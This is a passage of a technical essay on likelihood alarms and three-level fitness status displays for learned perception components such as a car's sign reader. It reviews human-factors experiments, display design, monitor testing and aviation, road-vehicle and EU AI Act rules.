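A two-state alarm stays green until a measurement crosses a threshold, then turns red. *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) explains that designers usually set this threshold low so that the alarm catches nearly every real problem. Because real problems are rare, most of the resulting alarms are false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) notes that well over half the alarms from some air traffic conflict detectors may be false.

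Suppose the sign reader is unfit in 100 of every 10,000 minutes of driving. The table compares two thresholds, with invented numbers.

| Threshold | Real problems detected | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Strict | 70 | 50 | 58% |

People tend to match their response rate to an alert's positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Clark and Bustamante give the example of an alarm that is right 20% of the time, which an operator will answer about one time in five. If drivers answered 16% of the sensitive alarms, they would act on only about 15 of the 95 real problems, because they couldn't tell true alarms from false ones. Psychologists call this loss of response the cry-wolf effect.

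Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that participants ignored many alarms when half of them or fewer were real. In one of their experiments, 8% of participants answered nearly every alarm when half the alarms were real, compared with 90% of participants when nine in ten were real.

False alarms can also make people doubt a green light. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, reported in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, participants in a high-risk situation re-checked more often after both all-clear signals and alarms when the system was prone to false alarms.

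### Adding a second threshold

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm as a remedy in 1988. It keeps the sensitive threshold and adds a strict one above it. An alert that crosses only the lower threshold is a warning, and one that crosses both is an alarm. In the sign-reader example, 120 alerts would be alarms, 58% of them real, and the other 470 would be warnings, about 5% of them real. The system still detects 95 problems, but the driver can see which alerts are more likely to be real.

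These levels show how probable a problem is, whereas many other graded alerts show how urgent it is. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from graded alerts in a cockpit traffic display. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, question whether that display was a likelihood alarm, because its levels reflected the distance between aircraft.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared alarms with two, three and four levels. Each of the 44 participants, all master's students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 20 minutes. They had 15 seconds to calculate how much of each chemical was missing, by subtracting one three-digit number from another, and order it. Meanwhile, an automatic system checked 100 containers of the finished product, 30 of which were faulty. When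 it raised an alert, the student had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, based only on the alert.

The checkers were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones. Their sensitivity, d′, was 1.7, which means that the average readings for faulty and sound containers lay 1.7 standard deviations apart. Each checker raised 68 alerts, of which 29 were real, and they differed only in how they labelled them:

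- With two levels, all 68 alerts were red alarms, with a positive predictive value of 0.43.
- With three levels, 16 were red alarms (0.88) and 52 were yellow warnings (0.29).
- With four levels, 16 were red alarms (0.88), 18 were amber warnings (0.50) and 34 were yellow warnings (0.18).

The students practised on 100 containers beforehand and then learned these values. The table shows which alerts they answered. The last two columns are estimates based on the positive predictive values, assuming students could not tell real alerts from false ones of the same colour.

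| Levels | Alerts answered | Needless repairs | Real alerts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 38 of 68 alarms | 22 | 13 |
| Three | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 52 warnings | 11 | 12 |
| Four | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 18 amber warnings, 1 of 34 yellow warnings | 9 | 9 |

Students with three levels made significantly fewer wrong decisions than those with two, and students with four made fewer still. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of faulty containers they failed to repair or in the number of correct orders.

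The students with three levels ignored 40 warnings, of which about 12 were real, given a positive predictive value of 0.29. The students with two levels ignored 30 alarms, of which about 13 were real, given a value of 0.43. The second threshold therefore moved the missed problems from red to the middle level but hardly reduced their number.

A designer should expect the same at amber unless amber automatically triggers an action, such as the speed cap. It is much less certain that the driver will watch the road, as amber also requires. The safety case should therefore rely on the cap alone and treat the driver's attention as extra protection. If the cap is not enough without an attentive driver, the car has to check that the driver is watching and start the fallback if not.

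But the students may have been right to ignore the warnings. They lost two points for a needless repair and two for a missed fault, so the best policy was to answer only alerts that were more likely to be real than false. With three levels, that meant ignoring all 52 warnings. Safety-critical work has very different stakes. In the earlier cost model, the penalty for relying on an unfit component was 200 times the penalty for a needless restriction. People would probably answer more warnings if the penalty for a miss were that large, but this experiment can't show how many more.

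### When people can check an alert

Wiczorek and Manzey had tested two-level and three-level systems on the same simulated plant with 60 participants. Participants who could not check the alerts answered 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings from the three-level system. With two levels, they answered about 70% of the alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey write that the third level reduced misses as well as needless repairs, but their response rates suggest that it did not reduce misses. With the same 29 real alerts, participants would have ignored about 10 with three levels and 9 with two.

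Participants made far fewer wrong decisions when they could open a picture of the raw data before deciding, and the number of wrong decisions no longer differed between two and three levels. Those with two levels checked 92% of the alarms. Those with three checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the alarms, and acted on the other alarms immediately. The third level still saved work, and its users completed more orders.

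A warning is therefore useful when it prompts a check, but the check in this experiment was unusually easy. A sound container showed 15 green marks and a faulty one showed 16, so participants could tell them apart by counting. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, made checking more demanding and found that a likelihood alarm had no advantage over a two-state alarm. The setting also affects whether a check is possible, since a clinician can study a flagged scan but a driver can't go back to a sign the car passed ten seconds ago.

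An unanswered warning can also cause problems later. Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012), in *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, had 60 students control a simplified water system while watching for two reactor faults. The first fault could make the indicators for the second misleading. A two-state alarm was right half the time. The three-state version split its alerts into alarms that were right 90% of the time and warnings that were right 10% of the time.

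Students with the three-state alarm for the first fault scored 0.92 at choosing which alerts to answer, compared with 0.47 for the two-state alarm, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The design of the test largely explains this gap, because the two-state alarm was right half the time and students had no reason to answer one of its alerts rather than another. The scores for diagnosing the faults after looking at the indicators are more informative, and rose from 0.92 to 0.97 for the first fault and from 0.66 to 0.76 for the second.

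However, students tended not to respond to the warnings, so they looked at the indicators less often. When only the first fault had a three-state alarm, they often did not know whether that fault had occurred, which made it harder to judge the second fault's alarm. Similarly, a driver who ignores the sign reader's amber status may not know the current speed limit when the status turns red and the car signals for a takeover.

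### More levels or a stricter alarm

*The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared three, four and five levels with 48 participants. Those with four or five levels made a higher percentage of correct decisions than those with three, but the difference between four and five was not significant. The paper concludes that four levels are best.

However, the students in the 2014 comparison may have simplified the four levels by treating yellow as green. They responded to every red alarm and two thirds of the amber warnings, but almost none of the yellow ones. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that a two-state alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well.

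Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this idea with 60 students, excluding one from the analysis because of missing data. They compared a sensitive two-state alarm, a strict two-state alarm, a three-level system and a four-level system. The strict alarm used the threshold that separated the two kinds of warning in the four-level system, which gave the alarm a positive predictive value of 0.69.

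The experiment measured how well the student and the checker together separated faulty containers from sound ones. Compared with the sensitive two-state alarm, only the four-level indicator and the strict alarm significantly improved this joint sensitivity; the three-level indicator did not. The strict alarm produced the highest joint sensitivity, and its users missed significantly fewer faults than any other group.

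The result is surprising because a strict alarm misses more faults by design. By the 2014 counts, it would show green for about 7 of the 30 faulty containers. But the students answered almost every strict alarm, so they added hardly any misses of their own. The students with four levels again simplified them. Ten of the 14 ignored most of the lower warnings, and half treated the higher warnings like alarms.

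This is a serious objection to showing people three levels. The evidence is not conclusive, since each group had only about 15 students and a real difference could easily go undetected. Joint sensitivity also tended to be higher with three levels than with the sensitive alarm. But of the four groups, the students with three levels tended to miss the most faults, and a safety device should reduce missed faults.

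Zirk and colleagues doubt that developers will adopt a strict alarm, because developers could be held responsible for the faults it misses. They see four levels as a compromise. They also point out that many medical problems develop gradually, so a stricter threshold for these may delay the alarm but not prevent it.

A machine with a three-level status can slow down at the sensitive threshold and reserve the display's loud signal for the strict threshold, an option the simulated plant did not offer. The driver then hears an alarm that is usually right, and the car still slows down for problems that cross only the sensitive threshold. People get the strict two-state alarm that worked best in the experiment, while the machine uses all three levels. This arrangement is suitable only if the amber restriction is safe without the driver's help.

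### How far the laboratory resembles real work

The simulated plant task is closest to working in a control room, or to a clinician's review of cases that software has flagged. It is a poor model of driving because each container left after a few seconds, whereas a car may stay at amber for many minutes. The participants were mostly students. They worked for a short session, and their mistakes cost them a few cents. They also knew how reliable each alert was, while a driver has to learn this from experience.

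The largest difference is probably the rate of real problems. In the plant, 30 containers in 100 were faulty. If only 1 in 1,000 were faulty, the same checker with the same thresholds would be right in about 1.6% of its red alarms instead of 88%. To reach 88% again, it could raise a false red alarm for only about 1 in 15,000 sound containers, compared with 1 in 35 in the experiment. A monitor for rare failures needs a false red alarm rate this low before its designer can expect drivers to respond as the students did.

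Extra levels also seem to help most when problems are rare. Clark and Bustamante had 40 students fly a simple flight simulation while an alarm system monitored the engines. When the probability of an engine malfunction was 10%, students with a likelihood alarm scored 0.77 for response accuracy, compared with 0.51 for those with a two-state alarm. When the probability was 90%, both groups scored 0.50 because they answered nearly every alert. The students were not pilots, and the score measures only whether they acknowledged the right alerts, not whether they dealt with the engine correctly.

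### Studies with drivers, pilots and clinicians

Recent work is closer to learned systems, but it has not yet settled whether showing their status makes people safer. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews earlier studies of what automated cars show their users and finds that the results conflict. In one study, a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty raised trust and awareness of the situation. In another, by Helldin and colleagues, abstract bars lowered trust, but drivers took control sooner.

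The bars may have been the better safety display. Drivers are right to trust a failing sign reader less, and taking over earlier gives them more time to slow down. Trust is also an unreliable guide to behaviour. Wiczorek and Manzey point out in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* that recent research has not confirmed the common theory that an alarm's reliability affects how people respond by changing how much they trust it. A study of a status display should therefore measure what drivers do when the component fails, regardless of how much they say they trust it.

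Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, put 60 people in a driving simulator and varied how reliably the car recognised road events, at 93%, 80% or 60%. They also distinguished false alarms from misses. A researcher could use the same setup to test a status display, by assigning green, amber and red to three such levels of reliability and comparing takeovers with and without the display.

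*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a pilot interface for an aircraft system that assesses the reliability of its satellite, inertial and lidar sensors. The system also learns how the pilot prefers to deal with an unreliable sensor. The interface shows the pilot what the system has learned and helps the pilot change the sensor. This gives the pilot something specific to act on, unlike a single coloured lamp.

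The evidence from medicine is also limited. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), a review, found only two studies that tested the effect of showing clinicians how certain the software was. In one, the information improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the software indicated high certainty, possibly because they accepted its answers too readily. In the other, explaining an uncertain recommendation helped only experts.

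The first result suggests that green needs as much testing as amber, because a green light could make people less likely to catch the remaining mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) had 72 physicians assess six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A good way to test green would be to plant errors in the same way and count how many the clinicians catch with and without the light.

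The University of California, San Francisco lists a closely related randomised trial, which tests whether adding a 95% confidence interval to an AI prediction helps clinicians diagnose patients with chest pain or shortness of breath.

### Choosing what to display

The table shows one possible display for the car with the sign reader. The messages follow the actions already chosen for each level.

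| Level | Symbol | Message | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Small green circle | Sign reader in use | None |
| Amber | Amber triangle | Fog: speed limited to 80. Watch the road. | One soft tone |
| Red | Large red square | Sign reader off. Take over now. | Repeated tone until the driver takes over or the car stops |

Colour alone is not enough to show the status, because some people can't easily distinguish red from green and bright sun can wash out a small lamp. Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment put a written message beside each light, even though the participants reported normal colour vision. The messages in the 2014 comparison ranged from "ok" through "potentially too high" and "probably too high" to "too high". A different shape for each level adds a cue that a driver can recognise without reading.

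The display should also give the reason for the status. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments* cites earlier work suggesting that abstract displays may hide the source of the uncertainty. If the display shows the same amber for fog and for a failed fog sensor, a driver in clear air may dismiss a valid warning about the sensor.

In the interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), six clinicians wanted an alert to show the level of certainty or the potential for bias in the prediction. Five asked for clear graphics with very little text, and three for colour coding with an explanation. One doctor remarked that clinicians use the tools that take the least effort. A short reason on the main screen, with the details one tap away, would probably suit most of them. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (2026) also proposes traffic lights for the uncertainty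 of models that analyse medical images, but stresses that clinicians need training to use them.

The message should state what the person has to do. According to the medical review, one study found that clinicians agreed with software more often when it gave instructions than when it only described the case. This helps when the instruction is right, but following a wrong one can be dangerous, so the instruction should be safe even when the status is mistaken. "Watch the road" is safe in this sense, but "Brake hard" is not, because braking hard on a false alarm could cause a collision.

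The green status needs careful wording for the same reason. "Sign reader in use" is accurate, but the monitor can't verify "All signs correct".

The position of the display also matters, because a driver watching a film will easily miss a triangle on the dashboard. In the simulator study for *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024), 215 people watched videos while a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, showed how uncertain the car was. A car could also show its status on the screen playing the film, and pause the film when the status turns amber.

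Finally, the screen can fail. If it freezes while showing a green circle, the driver will still see green after the car has moved to amber or red. The speed cap still works, but the driver might miss a request to take over. The tone should therefore come from separate equipment, and the car should treat a frozen screen as a fault in the human fallback.

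## Testing the status monitor and meeting sector rules

Testers can easily freeze a screen on purpose, but they will find it harder to catch a status monitor that works as built and still reports the wrong level. To catch this error, they need recorded drives whose true status is known. The true status is the level that the written definitions give once somebody has checked every sign. Testers can then compare the true and reported levels minute by minute.

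### Six ways to be wrong

Three true levels and three reported levels make nine combinations, six of which are errors. The table gives the expected cost of one minute in each combination, using the earlier cost model with L = 1000, l = 200, d = 5 and f = 50. The assumed probability that the sign reader is unfit is 0% when the true status is green, 10% when it is amber and 100% when it is red.

| True status | Reported green | Reported amber | Reported red |
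|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Amber | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Red | 1,000 | 205 | 50 |

Subtracting the cost of the correct report in each row shows how much each error adds. Reporting a true red as green adds 950 units a minute, reporting it as amber adds 155, and reporting a true amber as green adds 75. Overcautious errors add less: 50 for a true green reported as red, 25 for a true amber reported as red, and 5 for a true green reported as amber.

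The ranking of the errors depends on where the car is. On a road without a hard shoulder, f might be 100 instead of 50. A needless red would then add 100 units, more than an amber reported as green, so a tester should rank the errors separately for places where stopping is dangerous.

Now suppose that two monitors watch the same 10,000 minutes of driving, with these invented results.

| True status | Minutes | Permissive monitor: green / amber / red | Cautious monitor: green / amber / red |
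|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 9,000 | 8,900 / 90 / 10 | 8,300 / 680 / 20 |
| Amber | 800 | 200 / 590 / 10 | 30 / 720 / 50 |
| Red | 200 | 60 / 60 / 80 | 2 / 18 / 180 |

The permissive monitor is right 95.7% of the time. The cautious monitor is right 92% of the time, the same overall accuracy as the York monitor. But the permissive monitor leaves a failing sign reader in full use for 60 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for the cautious one. The permissive monitor's errors add 82,500 units of cost, compared with 12,590 for the cautious monitor's.

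Overall accuracy also depends on the weather during the test. On a foggier route with 5,000 green, 4,000 amber and 1,000 red minutes, the same two monitors would score about 83% and 91%, so the cautious one would now look better. They would still report 30% and 1% of true red minutes as green, provided that the red minutes had the same mix of causes. An assessor should therefore set a limit on that share first. The designer can then choose, among the monitors that meet it, the one with the fewest needless slowdowns. These slowdowns matter too, since the cautious monitor caps the speed for 680 minutes without good reason.

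Besides counting minutes, testers should check whether each change of level leaves enough time before harm. If a monitor turns red 20 seconds late, the table records an error of only a third of a minute, but the fallback may no longer have time to finish.

### Testing from the disturbance to the outcome

In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) surveyed how researchers design and evaluate such monitors. They ask for evidence that the monitor keeps the system out of every dangerous state, leaves it available for use and runs within time and hardware limits. In most of the studies they reviewed, the monitor raises a simple flag, and the researchers measure only how well that flag separates good inputs from bad ones.

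The survey describes three ways of making bad inputs. To test for unknown objects, researchers combine two datasets with different labels or leave some labels out of training. To test for changed conditions, they corrupt ordinary images or change the weather in a driving simulator. To test for attacks, they deliberately alter images to make the network fail. All three are useful for a sign reader, but a monitor that catches unknown signs may still miss fog. The designer therefore has to choose tests based on the hazards of the particular machine.

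The usual scores also suit a yes-or-no flag better than a three-level status. One common score, AUROC, is the probability that a bad input receives a higher suspicion score than a good one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't show whether the designer set the amber and red limits correctly. Another is the share of bad inputs that the monitor rejects when it accepts 95% of the good ones. For the sign reader, a tester could calculate such a score once for the green-amber boundary and once for the amber-red boundary. Even then, the score for the green-amber boundary would give the same penalty to a true red reported as green as to a true amber reported as green.

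A car can fail even if each of its parts passes its own test. Suppose that fog lowers the sign reader's accuracy at 0 seconds, the status turns amber at 4 seconds, and the car starts braking half a second later. It slows evenly from 130 km/h to the 80 km/h cap in the 10 seconds that the action table allows, reaching the cap at 14.5 seconds. If the car misreads a sign at 9 seconds, it is still going faster than 105 km/h, and nobody has shown that it is safe at that speed in fog. Only a test that runs from the arrival of the fog to the car's movement on the road would reveal this problem.

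Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison by Haq and colleagues in which simulation exposed several safety violations that offline tests had missed. Conversely, many perception errors don't matter. In Ferreira and colleagues' example, a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may still drive the same way, while one that misses a pedestrian may kill somebody.

Testers can replay the same trip in a simulator with and without the monitor, as Stocco and colleagues did for automated driving. The survey also describes three measures for such comparisons, by Guérin and colleagues: safety gain, residual hazard and availability loss. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 simulated trips end dangerously without the monitor. With it, 36 of those 40 end safely, but 2 previously safe trips end with a dangerous stop. The safety gain is 34 trips and the residual hazard is 6, including the 2 dangers that the monitor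 created. Those 2 are the ones that require a better fallback, but they can't be identified from the totals of 40 and 6 alone. Availability loss covers the needless slowdowns and stops in the other trips.

Simulated fog may still differ from real fog. The robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* needed 15 times the look-ahead that was enough in an idealised simulation. A sensible plan is to run most trips in the simulator, repeat a small sample on a test track and compare the timing of every step. If the real car takes two seconds longer than the simulated one to turn amber, the simulated results are too optimistic, and the testers have to correct the simulator before they rely on it.

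Researchers in different fields use different datasets and scores, so an assessor usually can't compare two published monitors. Ferreira and colleagues think certification requires a general way to calculate how perception errors affect the safety of a whole machine, but no one has found one. Until someone does, the designer has to show how these errors affect safety separately for each machine and each restriction.

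### How many trials a rare error needs

A true red that the monitor fails to report should be rare, and rare errors take many trials to rule out. If the monitor misses a share p of true reds, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a miss, the bound is therefore about 1%. A monitor that misses 1 red in 100 would still pass this test about one time in twenty. The next table shows how many trials stricter limits require, and how that number grows if the monitor makes a mistake.

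| Highest acceptable share of missed reds | Trials with no miss | Trials with one miss | Trials with two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The tester has to set the number of trials and the number of permitted misses before testing starts. If an engineer adjusts a threshold after a miss and reruns the same 300 trials, a clean result proves little, because the threshold now fits those trials. The adjusted version needs to be tested on new trials.

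A limit of 1% may also be too lenient. Suppose each car meets a true red once in 50 hours of driving. At a 1% miss rate, the monitor misses one red every 5,000 hours on average. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 8 hours a day reaches 5,000 hours in about six days. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often a missed red leads to a crash, which is a question for the safety case.

The trials also have to be independent, so 300 successive images of the same bank of fog count as little more than one trial. If the 300 trials consist of 100 with fog, 100 with low sun and 100 with a dirty lens, a clean result supports a bound of about 3% for each cause. The 1% bound applies only to the three causes combined, and only if they are equally common on the road, while causes the test omitted, such as snow, have no bound at all.

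At one true red per 50 hours, collecting 300 would take about 15,000 hours of ordinary driving, so testers have to provoke most of them in a simulator or on a track. Engineers can fill some of the gaps with later driving if they label part of what they check each week. In 3,000 independent, random clips from green periods, they would expect about 20 true reds under the permissive monitor above, but fewer than one under the cautious monitor. Ferreira and colleagues recommend repeating this kind of offline labelling periodically, because road conditions can drift from those in the original test.

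### Breaking the monitor on purpose

The monitor can also malfunction. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service, incomplete coverage and too many alerts among the possible causes, and recommends that designers specify what happens in each case. Testers should then cause these failures and check that the car responds as specified.

| Fault | How testers can cause it | What the car should do |
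|---|---|---|
| Stale input | Repeat one clear image with fresh time stamps | Leave green before the status would expire |
| Lost power | Unplug the monitor during a drive | Slow down or start fallback without it |
| Wrong threshold | Set the lower limit for green to 91% instead of 98% | Fail its start-up test and refuse to go green |
| Incomplete coverage | Cover the lower half of the signs with snow | Show amber or red, although no training image contained snow |
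| Too many alerts | Make ten components fail at once | Still deliver the takeover request on time |
| Weakness shared with the reader | Shine a low lamp into the camera that both use | Change level on evidence from another source |

The stale image is hard to notice because its fresh time stamps would pass a check of the message's age. The monitor should also check that the image itself changes, since a moving car's camera never captures exactly the same scene twice.

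A wrong threshold is harder to detect because the monitor runs normally. If the green threshold is wrongly set to 91%, it is still above the 90% threshold for red, so a check that the thresholds are in the right order would pass. A better start-up test feeds the monitor stored sets of images with known levels, including some just above and below each threshold. If the monitor shows green for an amber set, the car stays out of green until a technician corrects the threshold.

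Tests of the status monitor have to run often because the monitor might fail long before anyone needs it. If it breaks silently once in 10,000 hours on average and a technician tests it every 1,000 hours, each fault goes undetected for about 500 hours on average, so the monitor is out of order roughly 5% of the time. A test at the start of every two-hour trip reduces this to about 0.01%. The 0.01% figure covers only faults that the start-up test can find.

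Testers need a different measurement when the monitor and the sign reader share a weakness. Suppose the reader misreads 5% of signs. If the monitor misses 10% of those errors in every condition, the car will accept a misreading unnoticed at 0.5% of signs. But if half of the errors occur in low sun, and the monitor misses 80% of those and 10% of the rest, the figure rises to 2.25%. Testers should therefore report the monitor's misses separately for each condition that makes the reader fail. They should also disable the remote link during the lamp test, since *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires local protection to keep working when a central or remote service fails.

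### Rules for aircraft

A manufacturer must also meet its sector's rules. The provisions below cover monitoring, warnings and fallback to varying degrees, but none requires a three-level fitness status for a learned component.

The most detailed text for unmanned aircraft is F3269-21, the run-time assurance standard that ASTM approved in July 2021. Its recovery function can keep part of the aircraft's capability, so a designer could use it to build degraded operation. But the standard's defined terms don't include a graded status, so the designer would have to add amber as used here, where the learned component stays in control under tighter limits.

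Under the standard, the designer sets outer bounds for safe behaviour, and any violation counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system, even if the learned component caused it. This strict definition of failure is useful for testing. The monitor triggers at a stricter threshold inside the outer bounds. Manufacturers comply by writing requirements based on the standard into the aircraft's specification and then verifying them.

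ASTM also wants manufacturers to be able to upgrade the complex function (here, the learned component) after certification with few changes to the approval. This works best when the monitor checks only the aircraft's behaviour. An amber status based on a network's accuracy in fog, for example, needs new evidence after each retraining.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for learned components in civil aircraft in Issue 02 of a concept paper in 2024. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, its outputs stay within the expected performance limits and its confidence is high enough. The input check covers both the range and the distribution of the values. The height and speed limits in the German drone flights are an example of a range check, while a distribution check could use a statistical distance such as SafeML's.

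The system should also record the results of these checks, along with enough data to work out when the behaviour deviated, how severely and after which inputs. The explanation for the user should include a confidence indication where needed. These objectives do not specify how many status levels to use. EASA describes the document as a basis for later rulemaking, and it is not yet definitive guidance.

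Two terms in EASA's documents can mislead readers from the car industry. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "ODD" for those of the learned component. An aircraft may be inside its operational domain while its camera network is outside its ODD. EASA's AI Levels 1 to 3 describe how much the human does, from receiving assistance to having little or no part in the operation, and are unrelated to the green, amber and red statuses.

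EASA's formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Because it is a proposal, it doesn't require anyone to install a status monitor. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA didn't include this second proposal in the list of recent work it gave to a conference in September 2026.

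That list includes Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published in June 2026. EASA extended it to operations in which the human user is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. These operations demand the most of the fallback, because the system can no longer rely on someone in the cockpit to respond to a red status. The same conference paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person can realistically perform the expected role in abnormal operation.

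Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems. They expected the first version of a joint industry standard for such a process, ED-324/ARP6983, later that year.

### Rules for road vehicles

UN Regulation No. 185, which contains the new global rules for automated driving, was adopted on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers have to present a safety case showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, run a safety management system, and monitor and report on the vehicles in service. The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Such a regulation takes effect in every participating country that hasn't given notice that it disagrees or doesn't intend to apply it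 (United Nations, 2026).

According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the draft text sorts the system's performance into nominal, critical and failure situations. These categories describe what the vehicle has to cope with, so they don't correspond to green, amber and red. A child who runs into the road can create a critical situation even when every learned component is working well, and a foggy but empty road can justify amber without any immediate danger. A manufacturer who adds a three-level status has to show that the car is safe in critical situations both at green and at amber, when its sign reader is weaker.

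A required fallback ends in a mitigated risk condition, formerly called a minimal risk condition. In April 2026, the standards body SAE proposed changes to the rules for reporting failures to reach this condition. SAE explained in a GlobalAutoRegs entry that the text did not require a report when the vehicle reached the condition but stopped in an unsafe place, or when it came into conflict with other road users during the manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs lists late amendments to the fallback and data-recording requirements, so a manufacturer has to work from the adopted wording. In any case, the manufacturer's own tests should record where the car stopped and how the traffic behind it had to respond.

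A June 2026 proposal for the parallel global technical regulation comes closer to a graded status. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would have manufacturers describe how an automated feature responds to failures, for example by fallback, redundancy or the removal of functions. Removing one function while the others continue could serve as an amber action. The proposal would also require manufacturers to document the limitations of their simulation tools.

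On 1 October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council asked for a change to the rules on switching off certain automated features. In the version that GlobalAutoRegs lists, the car could start a handover at the user's request only if it could assess the user as available to drive. If it ended the handover process, it would have to promptly tell the user and give the reason. The request concerns handovers that the user starts, but a car whose status is red needs the same check before it relies on the user to take over.

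Software updates remain a difficult case for road vehicles too. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Dutch proposal for a UN meeting in late October 2026 would regulate vehicle AI mainly through the manufacturer's processes, including operational monitoring, and would avoid new approvals for model updates. The manufacturer would then be mainly responsible for noticing when a retrained sign reader needs new amber limits.

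The EU has its own binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022; consolidated version March 2026). Manufacturers that sell in the EU have to check both sets of requirements.

### The EU AI Act and other sectors

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it in a safe state. It also calls for overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and resistance to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Neither article prescribes status levels. A status display can support the human oversight that Article 14 requires, but the manufacturer would need evidence that a green light doesn't make people less watchful.

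The articles do not apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles. Under the Act, the EU must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes later rules for those sectors, which is why EASA drafted NPA 2025-07. The articles do apply directly to learned safety components in the supply of gas. If such a component regulates pressure, its designer must decide what a safe stop means, because closing every valve would prevent overpressure but could leave a hospital without heating.

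The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, including gas supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under other EU safety laws. A proposal summarized by the Council of the EU would have linked the dates to the availability of standards.

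The medical equipment standard IEC 60601-1-8 divides alarms into high, medium and low priority according to how serious the harm could be and how soon it could occur. Like cockpit alerts, these levels grade urgency, not fitness for use.

Railways have started with the operational design domain (ODD), which sets the boundary of use. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes its definition of the ODD from a 2025 German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004. The paper argues that other uses of AI would benefit from the requirements that already guide automated vehicles, and mentions a neural network that checks factory welds for defects. An ODD for that network could specify when the factory should send a weld to a human inspector.

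The table compares the main texts.

| Text | What is monitored | Who receives the warning | Fallback | Legal status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3269-21, unmanned aircraft | Behaviour of the complex function, the aircraft or both | The switch; a person may act as the recovery function | An assured recovery function | Voluntary standard; applies when a specification adopts it |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Inputs, outputs and confidence | The user, where needed; the results also go into a record | None set by the monitoring objectives | Guidance |
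| NPA 2025-07, aviation | No duty yet | No duty yet | No duty yet | Proposal |
| UN Regulation No. 185, automated vehicles | Driving performance, failures and events in service | The user, if the feature has one; authorities through reports | A mitigated risk condition | Adopted; binding in countries that apply it once it takes effect |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Operation and anomalies | The people who oversee the system | A stop in a safe state; backup plans are one option | Law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
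| IEC 60601-1-8, medical alarms | Conditions that call for an alarm | The equipment's operator | The operator's response | Voluntary standard that regulators may recognise |
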